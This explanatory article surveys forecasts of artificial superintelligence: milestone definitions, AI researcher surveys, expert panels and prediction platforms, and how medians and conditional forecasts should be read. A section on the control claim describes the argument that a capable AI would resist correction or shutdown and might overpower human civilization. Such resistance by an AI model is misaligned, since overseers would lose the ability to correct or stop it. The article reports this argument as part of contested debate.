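# When superintelligence might arrive, and whether people alive now must steer it

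## What is being forecast, and which claims must be kept apart?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and a small field of forecasters publishes estimates of when they might succeed. These estimates often come with a moral claim that people alive now have a special duty to steer superintelligence, meaning to act deliberately on whether, when, how or under whose authority anyone builds it. The moral claim requires different kinds of evidence from the forecasts. Forecasters also do not all mean the same event when they give a date.

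I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the classic early definition of superintelligence in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Writers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Good called the resulting very rapid growth in machine capability an "intelligence explosion".

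Most people now follow the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" is a little looser than Good's "all", so a machine that far surpassed humans in everything except a minor domain, such as perfume, would still count. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would not count, because it excels in only one domain. Nor would an assistant that does most office work about as well as an office worker, because it doesn't greatly exceed human performance. Neither definition requires consciousness or any particular motive.

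### The milestones, roughly in order

Breadth and margin are hard to check, so forecasters have defined earlier stages that are easier to check. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, uses four. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) places the lowest, the Automated Coder (AC), at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People would still choose the experiments at that stage, but the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would choose them itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR roughly where a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

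Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not only those in AI research. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) proposes a test: with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system should be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. For ASI, the test adds a margin. The system must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, who is defined as the middle performer if everyone who sat the SAT had trained for the task. The margin is meant to be precise, but it assumes that ability can be measured on a scale with meaningful distances, and some skills, such as diplomacy, have no equivalent of chess's rating system.

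Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar term and the loosest. Here it means AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight competing definitions. Some are based on economic value, some on autonomy, and one on a battery of psychological tests on which GPT-5 scored 57%. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term, except as a label for all of these together.

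Two more terms come from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents in 2023 gave medians of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, even though the two should arrive at nearly the same time, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom used "HLMI" for machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a far lower bar, and Sarma and colleagues use both senses.

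| Milestone | Threshold | What such a system could do |
|---|---|---|
| AC | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Write, test and repair the code for an experiment that a researcher has described |
| AGI | Roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks | Keep a firm's accounts, and learn its new software, about as well as competent staff |
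| SAR | A company would prefer it alone to the world's best human AI researchers working without AI | Decide which experiment deserves a month of computing time, run it, and build a better model from the result |
| TED-AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Outdo the leading specialist in designing a drug trial and the leading barrister in preparing a tax case |
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Rewire a house for less than an electrician charges |
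| FAOL | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Staff a hospital, from the operating theater to the laundry |
| ASI | Greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | Settle in weeks a question that has occupied a scientific field for decades |

The examples are only illustrations, and only AC, SAR, TED-AI and ASI have a firm order. AGI's place in the order depends on how it is defined. HLMI and FAOL also depend on physical ability and cost, so a superintelligence that had no robots and was very expensive to run would meet Bostrom's definition but not the survey's.

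Most "AGI dates" are for milestones that fall short of ASI. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats as an official AGI forecast. Anthropic's criterion was intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. That is somewhere near TED-AI, and a system could meet it without going far beyond the laureates. The AI Futures Project also means TED-AI when it plots its own "AGI" forecasts. The headline of its November 2026 update is about an intelligence explosion in 2027, but the forecasts at the top of the post are for SAR, which all its authors thought likely to arrive that year, and for TED-AI, to which they gave a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls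 both of these milestones "superintelligence" in his discussion of the update.

The mislabeling can make a forecast wrong by years. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, estimated in December 2025 that the step from AC to ASI had a 30% chance of taking less than one year and a 60% chance of taking less than three, which leaves a 40% chance of it taking three years or more.

A forecast date can also refer to different stages of the same technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects society. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users in two months. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and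 an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### How to read a date

A forecaster who names a single year is usually summarizing a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of belief over all the years in which the event might happen and the possibility that it never does. Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* argues for considering the whole distribution, and a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and is known for expecting advanced AI soon, shows why. One of his earlier distributions implied a 28% chance that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change civilization dramatically) would come during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. His median, the date by which he gave a 50% chance that the event had happened, fell in the next term. But 65% of the probability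 lay outside that term, so a government that prepared only for those four years would have ignored most of his forecast.

Medians also hide how lopsided a forecast is. Lifland's December 2025 distribution for AC put 10% before mid-2027, 50% before mid-2032 and 90% before 2085. That places 40% of the probability in the five years before the median and spreads the next 40% over more than fifty years. The spread for ASI was wider, with 168 years between Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates, according to a commenter on Ord's essay. Both sets of figures predate the group's November 2026 revision. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 45% chance of ever arriving has no median arrival date.

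Newspapers have also confused a forecast's modal year with its median. The modal year is the single most likely year, and it tends to come before the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. A co-author explained in a comment on *Broad timelines* that the year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, and 2027 was only the modal year. In January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with newer median-based figures. That comparison exaggerates how far the forecasters had moved.

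Many forecasts also apply only if a condition holds, usually that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had not been clear about this condition before, and that some of them had been assuming one thing while their documentation implied another. They now forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible.

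To turn such a figure into a plain forecast, a reader has to add the chance that the condition fails. Take some invented numbers. Suppose superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and suppose a slowdown is itself 20% likely. The overall chance by 2040 is then

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.

Anyone who quotes the 70% as a prediction is assuming, without saying so, that governments and companies will do nothing to slow down. This is also why Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts. An official can learn little from an unconditional probability about whether a particular policy would change it.

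### Timing, control and obligation

Good's 1965 paper contained early versions of three claims that people still confuse. The first is a timing claim, that superintelligence may arrive by a certain date. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The second is a control claim, that the machine may not be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good made such docility a condition when he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make. The third is a claim about obligation. Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early, which is the opposite of today's calls to pause. The century ended without the machine, which refuted his date but did not settle whether such a machine would be docile or whether people have a duty to build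 it.

A modern version appears in a few paragraphs of the November 2026 update. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027, judge that companies are not on track to align such a system (to make its goals match what people intend), and call it incredibly urgent to pause or pace development. Their biggest piece of new evidence was a report by METR, a research nonprofit, on the speed of progress at Anthropic. That report bears on the 2027 forecast. The judgment about companies needs evidence about alignment, and the call to pause or pace development needs a view about what people owe one another and whether a pause would work.

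The control claim is roughly that training shapes an AI system's behavior without guaranteeing its goals, which may therefore diverge from those of its makers. A system that plans well will tend to resist correction, because being switched off or altered would interfere with almost any goal. If it also greatly exceeds people in strategy, persuasion and engineering, the resistance may succeed. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects that AI systems that had improved themselves through a feedback loop could easily overpower human civilization in a conflict. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes her, notes that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested.

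Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, as in the sum above, and that if it arrives by then there is a 10% chance that people lose control of it. The chance of both is

60% × 10% = 6%.

Halving either the chance of arrival or the chance of losing control reduces the joint chance to 3%. If a new measurement persuaded everyone that arrival by 2040 is 90% likely, the joint chance would rise to 9%, but the 10% chance of losing control after arrival would stay the same, because the measurement was about speed. Similarly, a breakthrough in alignment could cut the 10% without showing when superintelligence will arrive. The two events don't have to be independent for the multiplication to work, since the 10% already assumes that superintelligence has arrived.

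The calculation behind the 6% does not cover whether people alive now have a duty to act. Someone could accept the 6% and deny any special duty, because they think nothing people do now would change it. Someone else could think the risk of losing control is zero and still feel bound to act, because whoever commanded an obedient superintelligence would hold enormous power.

The claims affect one another, partly because an early date leaves less time to prepare. Suppose the 60% chance of arrival by 2040 consists of a 30% chance of arrival before 2030, with a 15% risk of losing control, and a 30% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2040, with a 5% risk. The total chance of arrival by 2040 followed by loss of control is still 6% (4.5% plus 1.5%). If new evidence then moved all of the 60% to before 2030, that total would rise to 9%, though superintelligence would be no more likely to arrive by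 2040. The date matters here only because the example assumes that the added years of preparation would reduce the risk, which a forecast of the date can't establish.

Concern about safety can also affect timing, because governments or companies that fear losing control may slow development and delay superintelligence. With the invented figures above, if a slowdown were certain, the chance of arrival by 2040 would fall from 60% to 20%. The joint chance would fall from 6% to 2% if the risk given arrival stayed at 10%. Some of that reduction may only postpone the danger. If superintelligence arrived in 2050 instead, it would be just as dangerous to the people alive then, unless someone had used the extra years to reduce the 10% risk.

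## What do surveys of AI researchers say?

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on how long it would take to build a machine with adult human intelligence. Others have run many similar polls since, usually asking when machines will match or outdo people and rarely asking about superintelligence. In the latest large survey, the answers imply an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The same survey gives 2098 for what sounds like almost the same event, so it is hard to know how much to trust either date.

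### The 2012–13 survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report one of the few surveys that asked directly about superintelligence. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They used a less demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which required only a typical human's level in most professions. For each of 10%, 50% and 90%, respondents picked the year by which they thought HLMI would be that likely, or ticked "never".

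Respondents were then asked to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the probability that a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within two years, and within 30 years. Such a machine is close to ASI as defined here, though "most professions" is narrower than virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Replies | HLMI, 50% | HLMI, 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
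|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
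| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on participants in the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies and had chosen to attend meetings about building general AI. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom also report results from 123 people at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Of these, 41% thought that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than 50 years away, and another 41% said they would never come.

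The AGI participants had a similar effect on the superintelligence answers. Müller and Bostrom's summary says respondents expect superintelligence to follow HLMI in less than 30 years, but the most-cited authors gave this a 50% chance. The average dates for HLMI also leave out anyone who answered "never", as 16.5% did when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely.

Nobody in this survey gave a date for superintelligence itself, but the two sets of answers imply a rough minimum. A respondent who held both overall medians would think there was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it. That makes at least

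50% × 75% = 37.5%

for superintelligence by 2070. With the most-cited authors' medians, it would be at least 25% by 2080. The true figures would be higher, because HLMI could also arrive after the median year and lead to superintelligence quickly. The sum assumes that the wait after HLMI doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. The 2016 and 2022 rounds went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The later rounds covered six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025) reports 738 respondents for the summer of 2022 and 2,778 for October 2023. About 17% of those invited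 took part in 2022, and 15% in 2023.

AI Impacts sent out the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, the team analyzed 1,580 responses.

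AI Impacts' HLMI question uses the stricter definition, which covers every task. Respondents are told to judge what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. They must also assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL question has almost the same wording, but it covers occupations instead of tasks and omits the assumption about disruption.

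| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022, which was the figure AI Impacts first published. Small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.)

The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart. ChatGPT came out between those last two surveys. The wider choice of venues in 2023 probably doesn't explain the jump, because that year's respondents from NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers as everyone else.

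### How thousands of answers become one date

No respondent needs to have named 2047 for it to be the headline result. Each person gives three points, and each point pairs a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a curve with two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. It starts at zero on the day of the survey, climbs, and then levels off slowly, which leaves room for very late dates. Call the curve for respondent *i* F*ᵢ*(*t*), the probability that HLMI is feasible within *t* years. The combined forecast from *N* respondents is the plain average of the curves:

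F(*t*) = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + F*ₙ*(*t*)] / *N*

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose five respondents' curves give HLMI a 95%, 80%, 45%, 20% and 10% chance of arriving by 2047. The average is 50%, so the headline date would be 2047, even though only two of the five think HLMI is more likely than not by then. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is instead the median of the years that respondents named for a 50% chance.

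A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it has no natural place for someone who thinks HLMI may be impossible. The paper's 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues), explains that the team entered 100 million years when respondents wrote "never" or "infinity". The exact number made no difference to the results. The preprint also cautions that the narrow confidence band around the 2023 curve does not mean respondents agreed. The band is narrower than in 2022 because more people answered, and individual forecasts still varied widely.

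The form of the question affects the forecast more than the choice of curve. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and estimated years, such as how many years until HLMI had a 50% chance. The other half received fixed years and estimated probabilities, such as the chance of HLMI within 20 years. Both versions ask for points on the same curve, but in 2023 the respondents who estimated years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040), while those who estimated probabilities reached it after 34 (2057). The earlier surveys found the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives 2047.

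Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, and that version of the question produces earlier dates. The closest match in AI Impacts' 2023 data is therefore about 2040. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave the same year a decade earlier, although AI Impacts asked about a far more capable machine.

### Do researchers have a settled view?

The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is a good test of whether the dates reflect beliefs researchers held before anyone asked. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question, but AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so a difference in who answered can't easily explain the gap. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really think people will have AI that does everything better than they do and "then effectively sit on that for several generations".

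Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it, but they suggest several possibilities. They told only HLMI respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Some may have given the date when employers would replace all workers, despite the instruction to think only about feasibility.

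The order of the questions may matter too. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. Someone who has just thought through the hardest parts of a familiar job may well give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

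Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at that rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This appears to support the earlier dates, but each estimate covers only one area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median one.

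Researchers' answers differ by decades depending on how the question is asked, so they probably don't have a settled view of when machines will surpass people at everything. If they did, they should give roughly the same date whichever question they were asked. The 2042 date is therefore weak evidence that this will happen in the 2040s in particular. But it does show that many researchers, when asked in one way, no longer treat such machines as a distant prospect.

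Changes over time are more informative, since the wording has stayed almost the same, but they don't all agree either. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Both have come forward in each survey since. The 2023 survey also repeated questions about 32 narrower tasks from 2022, such as folding laundry or replicating a machine learning paper. Their dates came forward by only one year on average, while the HLMI date came forward by 13. Respondents in 2023 expected 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey to take until later than the 2016 respondents had. The HLMI date may have moved more because researchers revised their view of what would be left to do after the narrower tasks. They may also have been reacting to a general sense that AI was moving fast, which affects a question about "every task" more than one about laundry.

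### What would follow HLMI?

In a survey question much like Müller and Bostrom's, AI Impacts asks how likely it is that AI will be "vastly better than humans" across all professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30. The 2023 medians were 10% and 60%. For global technological progress becoming dramatically faster, the medians were 20% within two years and 80% within 30. AI Impacts has never asked for the date of superintelligence.

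Respondents also judged one version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years once AI systems do nearly all research and development. The median respondent gave it an "even chance" (41–60%) of being broadly correct. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical researcher doesn't expect an intelligence explosion but takes the possibility seriously.

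These answers have hardly changed. Four of the five medians were identical in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the fifth, the chance of vastly better AI within 30 years, rose from 50% to 60%. Over the same period, the predicted date for HLMI came forward by 14 years. The progress that led researchers to expect HLMI sooner apparently did little to change their views about what would happen afterward. Fewer than 400 people answered each question in any year, and people also tend to give round answers like 10% and "even chance" when they have no strong view.

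The same calculation as before gives a rough minimum for superintelligence. With a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance of vastly better AI within 30 years of it, the chance by 2077 is at least 30%. The minimum for 2049 is only 5%. Both figures are rough because the calculation combines an average of curves with a median. They also make the FAOL date look stranger. If HLMI arrived in 2047, the typical respondent would think it more likely than not that AI would be vastly better than people in every profession by 2077. Yet the answers to the FAOL question don't reach a 50% chance of machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116.

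Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees agreed that AI systems could come to improve themselves recursively but disagreed about when. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

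### Who answers, and who doesn't

AI Impacts' sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies. The survey finds people through their publications, and these companies have been publishing less at the six venues. AI Impacts acknowledges this limitation of its 2024 survey, according to Portfolio. If the pattern in the interviews holds more widely, including more of these researchers would give more weight to an intelligence explosion, and perhaps to earlier dates. They know about unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also chose to work at companies trying to build such systems. Sarma and colleagues similarly worry that expert surveys in general may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

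A bigger unknown is what the researchers who didn't respond think. In a comment on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that many researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk, may have left the survey unopened for that reason, and would have answered differently. With a response rate of 10%, even a modest difference between the two groups would shift the overall average noticeably. If respondents gave an average chance of 50% to HLMI by 2042, and the other 90% of researchers would have said 40%, the average for everyone would be 41%.

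The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, telling them that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". They then sent personal emails to 28 people who hadn't replied, urging them to take part, and three did. Two of the three expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than the median for their group, and one expected it much later. Three responses are too few to show whether the people who didn't reply held different views from those who did.

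Grace answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so a dislike of questions about extinction is unlikely to have kept people away. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent charity donation, which gave uninterested people a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. The 15% response rate is also ordinary for a survey of this size, since one analysis suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

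These are good reasons to doubt that a small group of worried researchers produced the results. But her strongest evidence is about the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment. People who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk, 5%, as the whole sample. It doesn't show whether they also gave the same dates.

The best evidence on how non-response bias affects the predicted dates comes from comparing groups that responded at different rates. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average researcher to answer in 2023, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the overall forecast earlier. But it wouldn't correct for differences of opinion within a group between those who answered and those who didn't, and AI Impacts accepts that non-response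 bias is hard to eliminate. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents answer differently.

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would not be a sample of skilled forecasters. Grace and colleagues point out that experts in a subject have often forecast badly, and that their own respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. The respondents may not realize how widely they disagree, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. The average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate if some are too early and others too late, but averaging can't remove an error that most researchers share, such as extrapolating from the past few years of progress.

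The fourth survey's answers were 21 months old when they were published, and they predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. Nobody can infer what the same people would say now from the earlier revisions, which were one year, then 13, then five. A small poll by Cybernews, an online publication, gives a hint. It questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years, but 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

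Respondents were more cautious about superintelligence. Only 6% thought that a system far beyond the best human experts in a wide range of fields already existed, while 21% expected one in six to ten years and 13% thought it might take more than 25. The poll had about a hundred respondents, so 6% is about six people, and its definition of AGI is much easier to meet than that of HLMI. For both reasons, the results can't extend AI Impacts' series to 2026.

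## What do forecasting panels, prediction platforms and company leaders say?

AI researchers know their field, but few have shown any skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to address this by asking experts and people with proven forecasting records the same questions, and by paying for accuracy. Its experts' median date for AGI is 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus expect a "general AI system" in the early 2030s, and the heads of several AI companies have given dates before 2030. Only a few of these forecasts are about superintelligence.

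### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in June 2025 and answers five or six new questions about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on its first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They recruited people policymakers would be likely to consult, and 339 experts answered at least one survey: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 1,400 members of the American public and 60 "superforecasters" answer the same questions.

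Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They have stayed accurate on such questions over several years, but nobody has had time to show the same skill at predicting events decades away.

Every LEAP question has rules for deciding the answer. Experts get $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes under a scoring rule that pays best when people report what they really believe. Many questions can be checked against outside data, such as a benchmark score. For others, respondents have to predict what LEAP's own members will say later.

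LEAP's AGI question in Wave 8 (April 20 to May 11, 2026) was of the second kind. Respondents gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out a demanding definition. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. A system that outperformed nearly every lawyer and programmer but was only as good as an average psychotherapist would not qualify.

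The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree. If a majority did agree, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

It would be a mistake to read 2050 as the year by which these experts think AGI is more likely than not, because the date ignores the 20% chance that no majority forms this century. Someone who held all the expert medians would put the chance by 2050 at

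80% × 50% = 40%.

The chance would be 60% by 2065, so it would reach 50% around 2057. The panel might also take a while to agree that AGI had arrived. And respondents may have had different thresholds in mind, since a footnote to the institute's own summary describes AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

One Wave 8 question comes closer to measuring expectations of superintelligence than the AGI dates do. Respondents rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, with electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. LEAP had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

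One short-range forecast looked slow before the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, AI could do tasks of 1.5 hours at that success rate. On May 8, METR estimated the figure at 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

LEAP's Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered AI's risks and did not ask for a new AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to devote Wave 10 to AI's benefits. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such restrictions could affect when AGI arrives, and LEAP's AGI dates should already allow for them, unlike the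 AI Futures Project's.

### The 23% that wasn't a probability

LEAP asked its panel of experts to predict what percentage of them would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario over the slow and moderate ones as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The average expert's answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as the chance that expert gave to rapid AI progress by 2030.

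The two numbers can be far apart, as the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explains. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should predict is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

Someone who held the same view of the panel and predicted a 23% share would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way, and at least one superforecaster has said he misread the question.

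The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question, saying they will be able to score it in 2030 even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. titotal would also have asked for the plain probability. A commenter on the post objected that even the slow scenario assumes faster progress than some optimists expect, because it includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher.

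Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, replied that the error had no large effect on its findings. That is fair for most of them, since the error affected one question out of 18. But that question most directly compared experts with company leaders, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The Wave 8 dates are better evidence that the experts expect slower progress. The Wave 8 question also depends on the panel's verdict, but the experts estimated how likely a majority was, so the 80% is a probability.

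### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus lets anyone submit a forecast and publishes a combined prediction. Anthony (2020), a member of the site, wrote its question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test (convince judges in conversation that it is human), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

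A second question, on the "first general AI system", has criteria that are harder to meet. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of it called *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The copy specifies a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car. Neither question requires the system to be able to do a human job.

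Metaculus's forecast dates vary considerably. In June 2026, its median for weakly general AI was June 2028. A copy of the site's question list from that July gives August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system. Another copy, probably from the same summer or a little later, gives September 2027 and November 2030, with the middle half of the distribution for weakly general AI running from September 2026 to November 2029.

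Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will arrive. In February 2025, the median forecast was 42 months, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Forecasters then expected weakly general AI in October 2027, which would put superintelligence in about April 2031. The same page gives July 2032 for the first general AI system, more than a year after superintelligence. Medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, and different people may have answered each question. The requirement that a general AI system assemble a model car may also explain the gap, since superintelligence could arrive before robots are dexterous enough to do that.

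Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with a strong record in forecasting competitions. In January 2023, eight people forecast when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that can pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. The AI would pass if at least half the judges rated it more human than at least a third of the human participants. The average forecast in Samotsvety (2023) was a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The eight people's median arrival years averaged 2041.

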